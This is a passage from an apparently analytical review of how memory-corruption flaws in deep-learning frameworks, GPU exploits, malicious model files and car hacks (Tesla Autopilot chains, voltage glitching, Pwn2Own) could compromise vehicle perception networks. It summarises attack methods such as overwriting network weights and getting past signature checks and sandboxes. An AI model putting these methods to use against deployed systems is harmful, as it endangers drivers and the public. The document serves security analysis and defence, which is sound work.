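Earlier in 2017, Stevens, Suciu and colleagues at the University of Maryland had looked specifically for flaws that make machine-learning programs give wrong answers. In *Summoning Demons*, they assumed an attacker who wants "silent failures" rather than control of the computer, similar to the attacker Wen and colleagues described eight years later. Stevens and colleagues ranked arbitrary code execution as the strongest form of control and denial of service as the weakest, but noted that an attacker might prefer a weaker method if it is harder to detect.

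An ordinary fuzzer detects crashes but not wrong outputs. Stevens and colleagues therefore changed their test program to crash deliberately when OpenCV's face detector found no face, and to exit normally when the image reader crashed. They gave the fuzzer a photograph in which the detector found a face, and it searched for altered versions in which the detector missed the face.

After 10.1 million altered versions, the method produced a valid JPEG file that Google Photos displayed as a recognisable person. OpenCV decoded the same file incorrectly, so its detector worked as designed but received the wrong pixels and found no face. The method succeeded in all five trials.

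This failure doesn't clearly fit any of the three states, because the file damaged nothing in memory and the program would have read the next picture correctly. As with an adversarial image, a restart would not help. But this attack does not depend on what the network has learned, so different networks using the same faulty reader would all get the wrong pixels.

The researchers came closer to producing the threat model's compromised state with Malheur, a tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour. Malheur stores the features of all the programs in one large table. A missing bounds check allowed a crafted archive to overwrite entries in that table, including entries for files the attacker had not supplied, so one malicious file could change the results for many harmless ones. The researchers switched off address randomisation for this test and did not measure how much the groups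 changed. The test supports the general idea that corrupting a program's data can change its conclusions, but it provides little evidence of how a perception network would respond, because Malheur is not a neural network.

The group found seven bugs in OpenCV, Malheur, scikit-learn and libarchive, which unpacks compressed files. Three received CVE numbers, and the researchers could exploit six of the seven.

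They also tested a simple defence, opening each picture with a second image library and rejecting it if that failed. Of 3,197 pictures that crashed OpenCV, the check let through only seven. But it accepted the pictures that hid a face without causing a crash, because these were correctly formatted.

### Changing a network's answers through GPU memory

Later work on GPUs provides direct evidence that a memory error can ruin a neural network's answers. *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024) showed that NVIDIA GPUs lacked protections that are standard on ordinary processors. Programs could overwrite code in GPU memory and execute data as code.

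To test what this meant for a network, Guo and colleagues deliberately planted a flaw in a GPU function that multiplies a matrix by a vector. The function didn't check whether its input fitted into the space reserved for it. An oversized input then let the attacker redirect the program and overwrite weights in the network's first layer. In one version of the attack, the researchers chose the new values and made them very large. In the other, they could choose which weights to change but not what to write. They tested four image classifiers, two trained to tell apart 10 kinds of object and two trained on 1,000 kinds:

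| Network (number of classes) | Accuracy before | Large values, 10% of first-layer weights | Large values, all first-layer weights | Unchosen values, 10% of first-layer weights | Unchosen values, all first-layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (10) | 87.37% | 10.00% | 10.00% | 87.14% | 10.83% |
| VGG-19 (10) | 83.56% | 13.46% | 9.66% | 74.90% | 10.00% |
| ResNet-50 (1,000) | 84.97% | 58.21% | 44.35% | 84.93% | 65.33% |
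| ViT (1,000) | 93.64% | 0.09% | 0.09% | 92.78% | 88.54% |

Random guessing would score about 10% with 10 classes and 0.1% with 1,000, so large values in a tenth of the first layer were enough to make ResNet-18 and ViT useless. The values that the attacker did not choose happened to be small and close to the original weights, so they did much less harm. Guo and colleagues described accuracy in this version as largely unaffected. That is true for three of the networks when they changed a tenth of the weights, but when they changed the whole layer, both 10-class networks fell to roughly the level of guessing.

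These results support the idea that a memory error can put a module in the compromised state (C). The network performs the same number of multiplications with bad weights as with good ones, so there is no obvious reason for its output to be late. The damage also persists after the input that caused it. A single error rate for all compromised modules looks even less suitable, since the same flaw could reduce ResNet-18's accuracy by a fifth of a percentage point or remove nearly all its useful accuracy. If a single module spent half its time healthy and half with ResNet-18's weights fully overwritten by large values, it would be right only about 49% of the time, compared with 85% in the single-module calculation based on Wen and colleagues' figures.

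Guo and colleagues had to add the flaw themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could do this to a real framework. They noted that fuzzing had found crashes and wrong calculations in the frameworks' GPU code, but no memory error that an attacker could exploit. They still thought such errors likely, and cited a study that found 13 buffer overflows in 7 of 175 common GPU programs. Their planted flaw also needed an input of unusual size, which a camera with a fixed resolution would not normally deliver.

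An attacker can also change the code that uses the weights instead of the weights themselves. Guo and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with the first attack on deep-learning frameworks through GPU memory, in 2021. According to *ShadowScope* (2025), a study of GPU monitoring, the attacker in such a "mind control" attack first gains control through a memory flaw in GPU code, then overwrites the functions that carry out the network's calculations so that they do nothing. The predictions become no better than random guesses. The result is essentially what Xiao and colleagues had suggested four years before the 2021 attack, when they described skipping model execution.

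A more selective change can be harder to spot. *GPUBreach* (2026) searched a network's GPU code for the one branch instruction that, when altered, did the most damage to the network's answers with the least effect on its speed. Running time changed by less than 6.6%. A slowdown of that size across the Sony Honda computer's whole perception and planning chain would raise its average time from 296 to about 316 milliseconds, still within the budget of 350. That computer does not run its network on a GPU, so the comparison only illustrates how a deadline monitor might miss such a change. Checking the weights against a clean copy would not reveal it either, because the weights are intact. The attack in the paper reached the code through Rowhammer, not a framework flaw, but a flaw that let an attacker write to the same memory could have the same result.

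Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Gerrymandering the Warp*, changed a program's decision without altering its code or hijacking it. GPUs run threads in groups, and the threads in a group can vote, for example to accept a batch of records only if every thread's record is valid. An attacker who changes the data that determine which threads count can exclude the only thread with an invalid record, so the program accepts the batch. The program still executes the expected instructions, so a defence that looks only for hijacking would miss the attack.

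The corrupted data changed the decision in all 102 test cases, and versions of the programs that verified the data before using it always gave the right decision. The test programs were not perception networks, and Santos-Grueiro supplied the corrupted data deliberately. The results are still relevant to the threat model because they show that an attacker may need to alter only a few valid-looking values to change an outcome. Santos-Grueiro mentions selection routines among the GPU programs that use this kind of data, and object detectors also select among many candidate objects.

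### From the GPU to the rest of the computer

The attacks on GPU memory described so far affect the network's data or code on the GPU. Roh, Choi and colleagues showed in *GHost in the Shell* how an attacker could also take over the program on the main processor that started the GPU work. They used a feature of recent Linux systems and NVIDIA drivers that gives GPU code direct access to the main program's memory. The feature saves programmers from copying data back and forth, but it also lets compromised GPU code read and overwrite memory it has no reason to access.

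One attack by Roh and colleagues targets a service that runs PyTorch and accepts data from its users. They assumed that one of PyTorch's GPU functions contained a memory flaw. Through that flaw, their code located the main program's contents in memory, which defeated address randomisation, and redirected the program to an address of their choice. They reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025. They also built a defence that lets GPU code reach only the data meant for it, and it blocked all their variants of the attack with negligible loss of speed.

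Real flaws have also led to complete takeovers. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the security company Wiz, describes a chain of such flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's software for running trained networks on servers. Wiz mentions altered model answers only as a possible consequence.

An attacker who controls a module's main program can make it answer correctly, answer wrongly or stop, and can switch between these from one frame to the next. The Petri net has no transitions for such switching. According to Roh and colleagues, the attacker could then try to take over the whole computer by exploiting a second flaw, for instance in the GPU driver, which such programs can often call even from inside a sandbox. If that succeeded on a computer that ran all three modules, the attacker could compromise them all at once. The voter and the restart mechanism would then be safe only if they ran where the captured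 operating system could not reach them, as Wen and colleagues proposed.

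## Do the reported CVEs support the threat model?

Wen and colleagues (2025) support their list of four attacks with four CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws. They write that these "confirm the presence of such vulnerabilities". The CVEs do confirm that deep-learning frameworks had serious flaws between 2021 and 2023, but only two are memory errors, and none concerns a network that gives wrong answers.

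### The four cited flaws

The table uses the standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The US government runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own scores to CVEs.

| CVE | Product | Flaw | What the attacker needs | Severity | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-25668 | TensorFlow | reads outside the memory it reserved | control over a setting of one operation | 9.8 | 2.11.1 and 2.12.0 |
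| CVE-2023-27506 | Intel's build of TensorFlow | fails to keep within a buffer | an account on the computer | 5.5 (Intel), 7.8 (NVD) | 2.12 |
| CVE-2022-45907 | PyTorch | executes text as code | control over that text | 9.8 | 1.13.1 |
| CVE-2021-39158 | NVIDIA's version of Caffe | asks for a software package that did not exist | a user who installs the attacker's package | 8.8 | 0.17.4 |

The TensorFlow flaw is in an operation that rounds numbers to a lower precision and converts them back. One of its settings, the axis, selects a dimension of the input, and TensorFlow did not check that this dimension existed. According to the CVE Program's *TensorFlow vulnerable to heap out-of-buffer read in the QuantizeAndDequantize operation* (2023), the flaw could cause a crash or allow remote code execution. TensorFlow's advisory, which Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-25668 tensorflow* reproduces, demonstrates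 the flaw with a short Python program that calls the operation directly. In a finished perception network, the engineers have already set the axis and the camera supplies only pixel values, so an unusual image should not trigger the flaw. An out-of-bounds read also doesn't overwrite weights by itself.

Intel says its flaw might let a user with an account on the computer gain extra privileges because of "improper buffer restrictions", according to GCVE's *CVE-2023-27506* (2023), an entry in a European vulnerability database. NVD puts the flaw in the general category of operations that go outside a buffer, so it is a memory error, but the description does not identify the faulty operation. Intel recommended updating to version 2.12 or later. GCVE's *CVE-2023-30767* (2024) later reported a second flaw with almost the same description in versions before 2.13.0, so users who stopped at 2.12 were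 still vulnerable.

The other two flaws involve no memory error. The CVE Program's *CVE-2022-45907* (2022) describes a PyTorch function that passes a line of text about data types to `eval`, which executes text as Python code. An attacker who controls the text can run any Python instruction without corrupting memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-45907* (2022), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists all PyTorch versions before 1.13.1 as affected.

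The Caffe flaw is a supply-chain risk. NVIDIA's list of required packages included `gfortran`, but nobody had published a package with that name on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. An attacker could have claimed the name and uploaded malicious code under it, according to the CVE Program's *Dependency injection in NVCaffe* (2021). This would most likely have affected a developer's computer before the network reached a car. If the attacker then altered the network, the "clean" copy used for restarts would also contain the alteration, as with poisoned training data.

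### High scores and unlikely attacks

The 9.8 scores are based on an attacker who can reach the flaw over a network, without an account or anyone's help. This is reasonable for a website that passes its visitors' requests straight to TensorFlow. A perception module that receives only camera frames is much harder to reach, so the scores overstate the danger there.

Experts can also score the same flaw differently. Intel judged that an attack on its build would be difficult and would need some action by another user, while NVD judged that it would be easy and need no such action. TensorFlow once had a mistake similar to PyTorch's in a command-line tool that also used `eval`. Its maintainers considered the impact "not severe" because people always run the tool by hand, according to CIRCL's *CVE-2022-29216*.

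CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reviewed the TensorFlow, Intel and PyTorch flaws in 2024 and 2025 and recorded no exploitation. EPSS, a statistical forecast, estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. In November 2026 the estimate was 0.16% for the Intel flaw, and Fluid Attacks lists 1.5% for the TensorFlow flaw despite its near-maximum severity. These forecasts cover ordinary computers and give little guidance on a targeted attack on cars.

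### The four attacks and their evidence

Compared with the four attacks that Wen and colleagues list, the CVEs cover the following:

| Attack | Support from the four CVEs |
|---|---|
| Denial of service | CVE-2023-25668 can crash the program |
| Memory exhaustion | none |
| Wrong answers through corrupted memory | none directly; CVE-2023-27506 might allow it |
| Control-flow hijacking | CVE-2023-25668 may allow code execution; CVE-2022-45907 and CVE-2021-39158 allow it without a memory error |

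The reported CVEs therefore support the compromised state (C) only indirectly, through flaws that might let an attacker take over a module and then change its outputs. The experiment by Guo and colleagues, which used a planted flaw, is more direct evidence.

### What a systematic search found

Christou, Jin and colleagues (2022) provide broader evidence in *IvySyn*. They built a fuzzer for the C++ functions that carry out individual operations in TensorFlow and PyTorch. It runs the developers' own tests until they reach one of these functions, then replaces the inputs with awkward ones, such as empty arrays, huge numbers or arrays of the wrong size. After a crash, the tool tries to write a short Python program that causes the same crash through functions available to ordinary users. If the program works, it shows that users can trigger the flaw without calling internal code directly.

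The fuzzer tested 1,159 functions, found crashes in 184 and produced working Python programs for 135. The frameworks' developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities, and 39 received CVE numbers. In *IvySyn*, a summary for Brown University, Christou (2023) called the number surprisingly large, given that Google tests TensorFlow continuously.

Christou and colleagues then examined what an attacker could do with each of the 135 programs. Their results break down as follows:

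| Cause of the crash | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework stopped itself after a failed check | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| Arithmetic error, such as division by zero | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Use of an empty (null) memory address | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| Other invalid read | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Other invalid write | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Invalid access in GPU code, not analysed further | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **86** | **49** | **135** |

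The first three rows contain 104 programs, or 77%. Christou and colleagues concluded that the flaws in these rows could crash the framework but would not directly let an attacker read or change memory. Such a crash would take a module straight from healthy (H) to non-operational (N), the transition missing from the Petri net.

Only the five invalid writes could directly overwrite a weight. Christou and colleagues also count the 22 invalid reads as serious, because an attacker who controls the address may be able to turn them into wider access. A read could also reveal where the program's code and data are, which would weaken the address randomisation that Wen and colleagues rely on.

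The share of crashes is high partly because the fuzzer detected only crashes. It could miss a stray write that landed in valid memory and left the module compromised but still responding.

The 56 cases in the first row are also less alarming than they look. TensorFlow, unlike PyTorch, is designed to stop when certain internal checks fail. For a car that can restart quickly, stopping is usually better than continuing with damaged data.

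One of the TensorFlow flaws would have been a better example for Wen and colleagues' third attack than any of the CVEs they chose. It was in a function that counts the changes needed to turn one sequence, such as a word, into another. TensorFlow calculated where to store the result and checked that the position was not too high, but did not check whether it was negative. A crafted input could therefore make it write to memory before the start of the output array. Christou and colleagues report that the flaw received a high severity score because an attacker could use it to take control of the program or change its data. However, the flaw could harm a car only if the car's software ran this function, and a network that recognises traffic signs has no obvious reason to use it.

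### Why PyTorch had one CVE and TensorFlow had 407

Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, counted the CVEs of five projects up to 10 January 2023. They also searched the projects' code changes for words such as "crash", "overflow" and "malicious", and two of the researchers read the matching changes to decide which had fixed a vulnerability.

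| Project | CVEs | Vulnerabilities identified in the study |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 407 | 2,154 |
| OpenCV | 35 | 563 |
| PyTorch | 1 | 217 |
| Caffe | 0 | 70 |
| Keras | 0 | 45 |

TensorFlow had about 400 times as many reported CVEs as PyTorch. It had only about twice as much C and C++ code, which explains very little of the gap. The gap more likely reflects a difference in reporting than a difference in vulnerability, because TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories.

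The results of Christou and colleagues also contradict the CVE count. They found slightly more invalid reads and writes per function tested in PyTorch (19 in 747 functions) than in TensorFlow (8 in 412), excluding null addresses and the unanalysed GPU cases. Of the three flaws they describe in detail, the one in PyTorch let an attacker write eight chosen bytes at a chosen distance from a list, and they mention no CVE for it. The two in TensorFlow both had CVE numbers, although one could only stop the program.

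CVE counts also depend on how hard researchers search for vulnerabilities. TensorFlow's total rose from 34 CVEs in 2020 to 243 in 2021 and 407 by January 2023. Researchers were testing it with new tools in that period, and a single tool like the one Christou and colleagues built could add dozens of CVEs, so the framework is unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous.

The larger figures from code changes may instead overcount, because Lai and colleagues use "vulnerability" broadly. Their examples include a division by zero in a Keras layer and dead code (code that never runs). Many of these are ordinary programming mistakes that an attacker might be unable to exploit. The CVE column is also incomplete. It lists none for Caffe, although NVIDIA's version had received CVE-2021-39158 in 2021.

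Lai and colleagues' findings on causes are more useful for the threat model than their totals. About 97% of the flaws specific to deep learning came from missing checks on an algorithm's parameters or on the size, shape, type or values of an array, as with TensorFlow's unchecked axis. In a car, engineers normally fix the parameters and array sizes before installation, so an attacker could reach few of these flaws by controlling only what the camera sees, but many more by changing the model file.

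Other databases can make counting harder by giving one flaw several identifiers. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, added the 2023 Intel flaw twice in July 2026, as *PYSEC-2026-1465* (2026) for one package and *PYSEC-2026-3385* (2026) for another. Corgea's *TensorFlow has a heap out-of-buffer read vulnerability in the QuantizeAndDequantize operation* lists five other identifiers for CVE-2023-25668, three of them dated 2026. Counting every 2026 identifier as a new flaw would include several that developers had fixed three years earlier.

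### What a project counts as a vulnerability

A CVE count also depends on what the developers accept as a security problem. Under an older version of their security policy, TensorFlow's developers classified any bug as a vulnerability if it made the software access memory it did not own or stop without exiting properly. Most of the crashes Christou and colleagues found would qualify.

Under the newer, much narrower policy, TensorFlow recognises memory corruption as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through "production-grade, benign models". Anyone reporting such a flaw should demonstrate an attack on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company. A short program that calls one operation with a strange setting, like the demonstration for CVE-2023-25668, would not meet this standard. If TensorFlow's CVE count falls under the new policy, the narrower definition could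 explain the drop even if the code has not improved.

TensorFlow's newer definition is more useful for the threat model because a car's perception network is a benign model in production, and the threat is that an attacker could exploit the framework while that network runs. One CVE that met this definition would be stronger evidence than any of the four that Wen and colleagues cite.

Neither policy treats memory exhaustion in itself as a vulnerability. Under the older policy, if an operation copies an array so many times that the computer runs out of memory, TensorFlow behaves correctly if it reports the error and exits cleanly, although the surrounding system may then have a vulnerability of its own. The newer policy accepts that one model could bring down a whole server by exhausting its resources, and leaves operators to set limits and restart the server. In a car, a module that exits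 cleanly is still non-operational (N). The lack of a memory-exhaustion CVE among the four is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Christou and colleagues treated memory exhaustion similarly. They ended a test if a function used more than its 16 gigabytes of memory, but listed this separately from finding a crash. The 135 programs therefore don't show how easily an attacker could exhaust a module's memory.

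Policies on model files also differ. TensorFlow warns that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code, so it does not count harm from such a model as a flaw in the framework. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, describes code injection in Keras 2 as a vulnerability and a common weakness of systems that package data with code. Two frameworks could therefore expose a car to much the same danger from a malicious model file, yet only one might have a CVE for it.

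### A PyTorch flaw from 2026

PyTorch saves weights in checkpoint files using pickle, a Python format that can contain code as well as data, so it offers a `weights_only` option that restricts what a file may load. GCVE's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) describes CVE-2026-24747, published in January 2026. In versions before 2.10.0, a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory even with `weights_only` on, and might let the attacker run code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) gives a severity of 8.8 and notes that someone has to load the file. CISA had recorded no exploitation by the end of that January.

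This flaw fits the threat model better than the four older ones because it corrupts the memory of the program that loads the network. It also suits an attacker who can replace a model file but has no account on the computer, although that attacker could cause wrong answers more simply by putting bad weights in the file. The flaw mainly adds the possibility of controlling the whole program. A scheduled restart that reloaded the same file would run the exploit again, so the defence depends on checking where the file came from before loading it.

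People may keep running an old version even after a fix exists. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable in two releases of Debian, a widely used Linux system, although PyTorch's developers had fixed the flaw in 2.10.0.

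## Could an attacker reach these flaws in a real car?

Security researchers have taken full control of driving computers from production cars. They got in through a web browser, a software updater and a chip's power supply, and none of these attacks needed a flaw in a deep-learning framework.

### The software that runs the networks

The four CVEs that Wen and colleagues cite concern TensorFlow, PyTorch and Caffe. Vehicles often run the finished network with other software. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses TensorRT. Autoware Foundation's *autoware tensorrt common* describes a shared library that loads a network from a file in ONNX, a format for moving networks between frameworks, and sets up the TensorRT engine. NVIDIA provides TensorRT for DriveOS, its operating system for car computers. openpilot, the driver-assistance software from comma.ai, originally used Qualcomm's inference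 software but now uses only tinygrad, a small framework.

Tesla wrote much of its own software. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) examines a Model S's Autopilot computer, which ran a heavily customised Linux. Tesla had converted the neural network's 32-bit arithmetic to 8-bit integers and used its own private code for some layers. One network file was named `fisheye.prototxt`. Caffe uses that extension for network descriptions, but the name alone does not show that the car ran Caffe's code.

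These vehicles may have flaws in TensorRT, tinygrad or Tesla's own code, which a count of framework CVEs would miss. But a training framework can still end up in a car. PyTorch has a C++ library for running trained networks, and a developer who builds it into driving software includes its flaws too.

Autoware also builds TensorRT engines on the vehicle's computer, although TensorRT does not require this. Autoware Foundation's *BEVDet for Autoware* describes a six-camera detection network that the foundation distributes as an ONNX file. Autoware builds the engine from this file when it first starts, so the code that reads model files is present in the vehicle, where a crafted file could reach it.

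### Camera frames

Xiao and colleagues attacked OpenCV with malformed image files, but a car's camera does not normally send files. In the Model S that Keen examined, the cameras connected directly to the main chip and delivered raw frames of 1280 by 960 pixels at 16 bits per pixel. The software removed a few lines from each frame, compressed the brightness range and wrote the result to the network's input buffer. A raw frame has no BMP header to falsify or colour table to overflow, so someone who puts a picture in front of the car can change only the pixel values.

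The remaining flaws are those that unusual pixel values can trigger. Driving through glare and darkness has probably exposed many of them already, but an attacker could search for pixel combinations that never occur naturally.

Xiao and colleagues gave two reasons why a directly connected camera lowers the risk but does not remove it. An attacker might compromise the sensor and send data that no real scene would produce. If the camera instead sends its data to a cloud server that runs the network, the attacker could work out the protocol and attack the server. The cloud case hardly applies to driving, because the main perception network runs in the car.

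To reach these flaws through the camera, an attacker would first have to replace it, tamper with its connection or exploit its firmware. Car makers can make this harder. NVIDIA (2025) lists features in DriveOS 7.0 that can authenticate the camera, drop corrupted messages and report frozen or delayed frames.

### Maps and media

Maps, songs and web pages do arrive as files, so the programs that read them face the same kinds of malformed input as an image library. Many of these programs run on the infotainment unit, the computer behind the central screen. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Automotive Returns to Tokyo with Expanded Chargers and More* (2025), an announcement from the organisers of a hacking contest, calls this unit the gateway to a car's internal systems. The unit provides navigation and Wi-Fi and connects to other units through the CAN bus, a network that carries commands around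 the car.

An attacker who gets in through a file on a USB stick controls the infotainment unit but still has to reach the driving computer, and then needs another flaw there to access the perception process.

The driving computer may also read maps. In Apollo, routing and localisation data go to the planning module, so a malformed map would most likely compromise a program outside perception. Apollo runs its modules in containers, which are restricted environments on a shared Linux system, so the attacker would have to break out of one container and then interfere with another. Lucchetti and colleagues assume that the critical containers would run on a real-time operating system with stronger isolation in a finished car.

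### Model files and updates

Updates are a more direct route because they are meant to replace software and neural networks. To misuse one, an attacker needs the manufacturer's signing key, a flaw in the signature check, or access to the files before the manufacturer signs them. DriveOS can authenticate update packages. It can also refuse an older version of its file system, which would stop an attacker from reinstalling software with a known flaw.

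Tesla also encrypts the network's weights. *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, describes how the car downloads the encrypted weights and decrypts them in secure memory that belongs to the neural processing unit. The decrypted weights never leave that memory, so an attacker who controlled only the ordinary processor would have difficulty overwriting them, but might still change the network's input or output.

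Signature checks can fail for trivial reasons. In 2017, researchers at Keen, a laboratory of the Chinese company Tencent, ran their own software on Tesla's gateway, the unit that connects the car's internal networks. *Over-the-Air*, by Nie, Liu and colleagues, explains that the gateway's file service refused to rename a file to `boot.img`, the name of the start-up software. Tesla's updater could use that name, but only after checking the signature. The researchers put a space in front of the name. The service accepted it as a different name, the file system removed the space, and the gateway ran their software at the next restart.

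Open-source projects depend on whoever publishes the model. The foundation distributes Autoware's six-camera network through Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Without exploiting a memory flaw, someone who took over the publisher's account could replace the network for everyone who downloaded it afterwards.

### From a web page to the steering wheel

Keen's researchers also reached the Autopilot computer remotely in their 2017 work, and they presented the details at the Black Hat conference in 2018. Tencent Keen Security Lab calls it the first demonstration of a remote attack on Autopilot. They had to get through three barriers:

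1. They used a memory flaw in the infotainment unit's web browser to run their own code there.
2. The browser ran in a sandbox that restricted what it could do. A second flaw, in an NVIDIA component of the Linux kernel, gave them root access, which is complete control of the operating system.
3. From the infotainment unit, they contacted the Autopilot computer's updater over the car's internal network. It accepted two commands without authentication, and together these let them download a file that contained a password. With that password they could run any command on the Autopilot computer as root.

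Nie and colleagues say the second step took a lot of work. In 2016 they had used a well-known kernel flaw, but Tesla had since fixed almost all such flaws and installed a newer kernel, so they had to find a new flaw. Tesla fixed the whole chain after they reported it. The 2019 report includes another attack on the updater, which worked on software version 2018.6.1. Tesla fixed it in 2018.24.

The researchers used root access to steer a Model S with a gamepad. They inserted code into the program that sends Autopilot's commands to the rest of the car. The car protected its steering messages with counters and timestamps, and a separate chip forwarded them to the steering system. These protections didn't stop the attack because the researchers changed the steering angle inside genuine messages just before the program finished them.

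The attack could turn the steering wheel without restriction when the car was parked. It worked at about 8 km/h after the driver switched from reverse to drive. With adaptive cruise control on, it also worked without restriction at high speed.

This is a problem for the threat model because an attacker with this much access has little reason to corrupt a neural network. Changing the steering angle has a more immediate and predictable effect, and a voter that compares several perception modules would not detect the change, since all of them could be healthy.

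Keen also interfered with perception. To look for adversarial images, the researchers replaced camera frames in the memory of the running vision program. One nearly invisible change raised the network's estimate of rain from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. The researchers did not report trying to change the network's weights, though they probably could have, because this older computer lacked the secure weight memory of Tesla's later hardware.

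Two details of the same computer make a simultaneous compromise more plausible. Most of the vision tasks used one large network, so a single attack could affect the detection of lanes, cars and other objects together. The board's two main processors ran essentially the same software, and the researchers expected their attack to work on both. The second processor appeared to do little of the driving work, so it was probably not a full backup.

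### Attacks with the computer on a workbench

Tesla later replaced NVIDIA's processors with its own chips. Researchers from the Technical University of Berlin gained root access to this newer hardware in 2023 (CCC, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, 2023, talk announcement). They used voltage glitching, which briefly lowers a chip's supply voltage to cause an error. Keysight (2024) identifies the target as hardware 3, whose security processor checks the signatures of all software that loads after it.

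The students who hacked Tesla's autopilot needed the computer itself, but little money. The Berliner's *Berlin students hack Tesla's autopilot mode* reports that they spent a few hundred euros on tools and bought the circuit board from a local scrap dealer.

The group then repeated the attack on hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. When this computer starts, it reads a root certificate, which identifies whose signatures to trust, and compares it with a value stored permanently in the chip. The researchers substituted their own certificate and glitched the chip so that it accepted the substitute. From then on, it accepted software they had signed.

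Kühnapfel and colleagues succeeded 292 times in 60,083 attempts. At about 33 attempts a second, they succeeded roughly once every six seconds. They measured this on only one chip, but they found no new defences compared with hardware 3.

This attack requires physical access to the car's computer, so nobody could carry it out on a passing car. The researchers removed capacitors from the board, disconnected a voltage regulator and wired in their own electronics. A thief or dishonest mechanic would need time alone with the computer to do the same, and could damage the brakes more easily.

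Glitching is more useful for preparing a remote attack. An attacker with root access to one computer can read its software and search for flaws shared by every car of the same type. The researchers could also extract the key that protects the weights, although the chip's own root key appeared to be safe. The weights would help an attacker find adversarial images or the few bits that do the most damage when flipped.

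### What contestants reached at Pwn2Own

At Pwn2Own Automotive, security researchers win money for attacks that they demonstrate on site. The January 2026 rules from the Zero Day Initiative set separate prizes for different computers in a Tesla:

| Target | Prize |
|---|---|
| Infotainment, through a passenger USB port | $35,000 |
| Cellular unit | $75,000 |
| Infotainment, with unrestricted root access | $150,000 |
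| Autopilot, through the diagnostic or infotainment network | $200,000 |
| Autopilot, fully remote | $400,000 |
| Autopilot, fully remote with unrestricted root access | $500,000 |

Pwn2Own's organisers clearly treat Autopilot as a separate and harder target. Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* says that a contestant may have to exploit the infotainment system to reach Autopilot. The prizes are only a rough guide to difficulty, since the organisers may also pay more for attacks with worse consequences.

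At the Pwn2Own Automotive contest in January 2026, the only entry against a Tesla vehicle targeted the infotainment system, and nobody entered an attack on Autopilot. Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* that the security company Synacktiv took control through the USB port by combining an information leak with a write outside the reserved memory. Across all targets, including car chargers, contestants demonstrated 76 previously unknown flaws and won $1,047,000 (Childs, 2026).

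The lack of Autopilot entries, despite a prize of up to half a million dollars, suggests that a remote attack on Autopilot was much harder to prepare than one on the infotainment system. It doesn't prove that the Autopilot computer is secure. Contestants may have preferred targets that needed less preparation, and the rules excluded attacks requiring physical access unless otherwise stated, which would rule out voltage glitching.

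One contestant also took over Automotive Grade Linux, an operating system that the organisers believe is in many recent Mercedes, Subaru, Mazda and Toyota cars. Childs lists three flaws used in the attack: a read outside the reserved memory, memory exhaustion and a heap overflow. Wen and colleagues treat memory exhaustion as a way to crash a module, but in this attack it was one step in a takeover.

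Infotainment units can stay vulnerable for years. *Pwn2Own Tokyo 2026* (Bieri, 2026) describes his team's work on an Alpine unit that owners can add to an existing car. Alpine had not fixed any of the remote-code flaws from earlier contests, so the team's exploit from the previous year still gave them access to newer firmware. An attacker who controls such a unit can disturb its screen and sound. Whether the attacker can also affect the rest of the car depends on how the unit connects to it.

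Other wireless parts are also separate from the driving computer. The Russian news article *Кто-то ещё управляет вашей Tesla* (Antipov, 2026) describes an attack on a Tesla unit called VCSEC through the tyre-pressure sensors. The contest rules list VCSEC and Autopilot as different targets, so access to one does not give access to the other.

Contestants can prepare for months but must finish each attempt within ten minutes. The Petri net assumes a constant rate of compromise, so it cannot represent this pattern. The organisers offered an extra $50,000 for keeping root access to Autopilot after a reboot. An attacker who achieved this would still have access after a scheduled restart of one module.

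### NVIDIA's Jetson flaws

In March 2026, NVIDIA disclosed two flaws in the software of Jetson, its line of small computers for robots and other devices. NVD describes one of them, CVE-2026-24148, as an error during start-up that can leave part of the system with an insecure default setting. An attacker might use it over a network, without an account, to read encrypted data or alter data. The attacker might also partly disrupt service on devices that share the same machine ID.

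The other flaw, CVE-2026-24154, requires physical access. According to NVD, an attacker could insert incorrect arguments into the commands that start the system, which might let them run code. Either flaw might let an attacker change a stored model without touching the deep-learning framework.

Both flaws affect Jetson computers with Xavier and Orin chips, and CVE-2026-24154 also affects Jetson Thor. Neither entry lists a product from DRIVE, NVIDIA's line for cars. Jetson and DRIVE share chip families but run different operating systems, Jetson Linux and DriveOS, so a flaw in one does not necessarily exist in the other. The flaws would matter directly for an experimental vehicle or delivery robot with a Jetson computer, but they are only indirect evidence about production cars.

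DriveOS also has defences against similar attacks. It can verify all start-up software, and its production version can disable remote login and remove debugging tools. It randomises memory addresses too, which supports Wen and colleagues' assumption that an attacker has to adapt an exploit after a restart. But address randomisation would not have stopped Keen's attack on the updater, because the attack used valid commands and a genuine password.

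### No known case on the road

There appears to be no public case of an attacker corrupting the weights or code of a perception model in a car on the road. Keen's experiments came closest, but the researchers changed the network's input and the steering commands on their own test car.

They also attacked a Model S without breaking into its computer, by putting small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The lane-keeping system treated the stickers as a lane marking that led into oncoming traffic. The network's weights and code were intact, so this was an adversarial attack on a healthy module.

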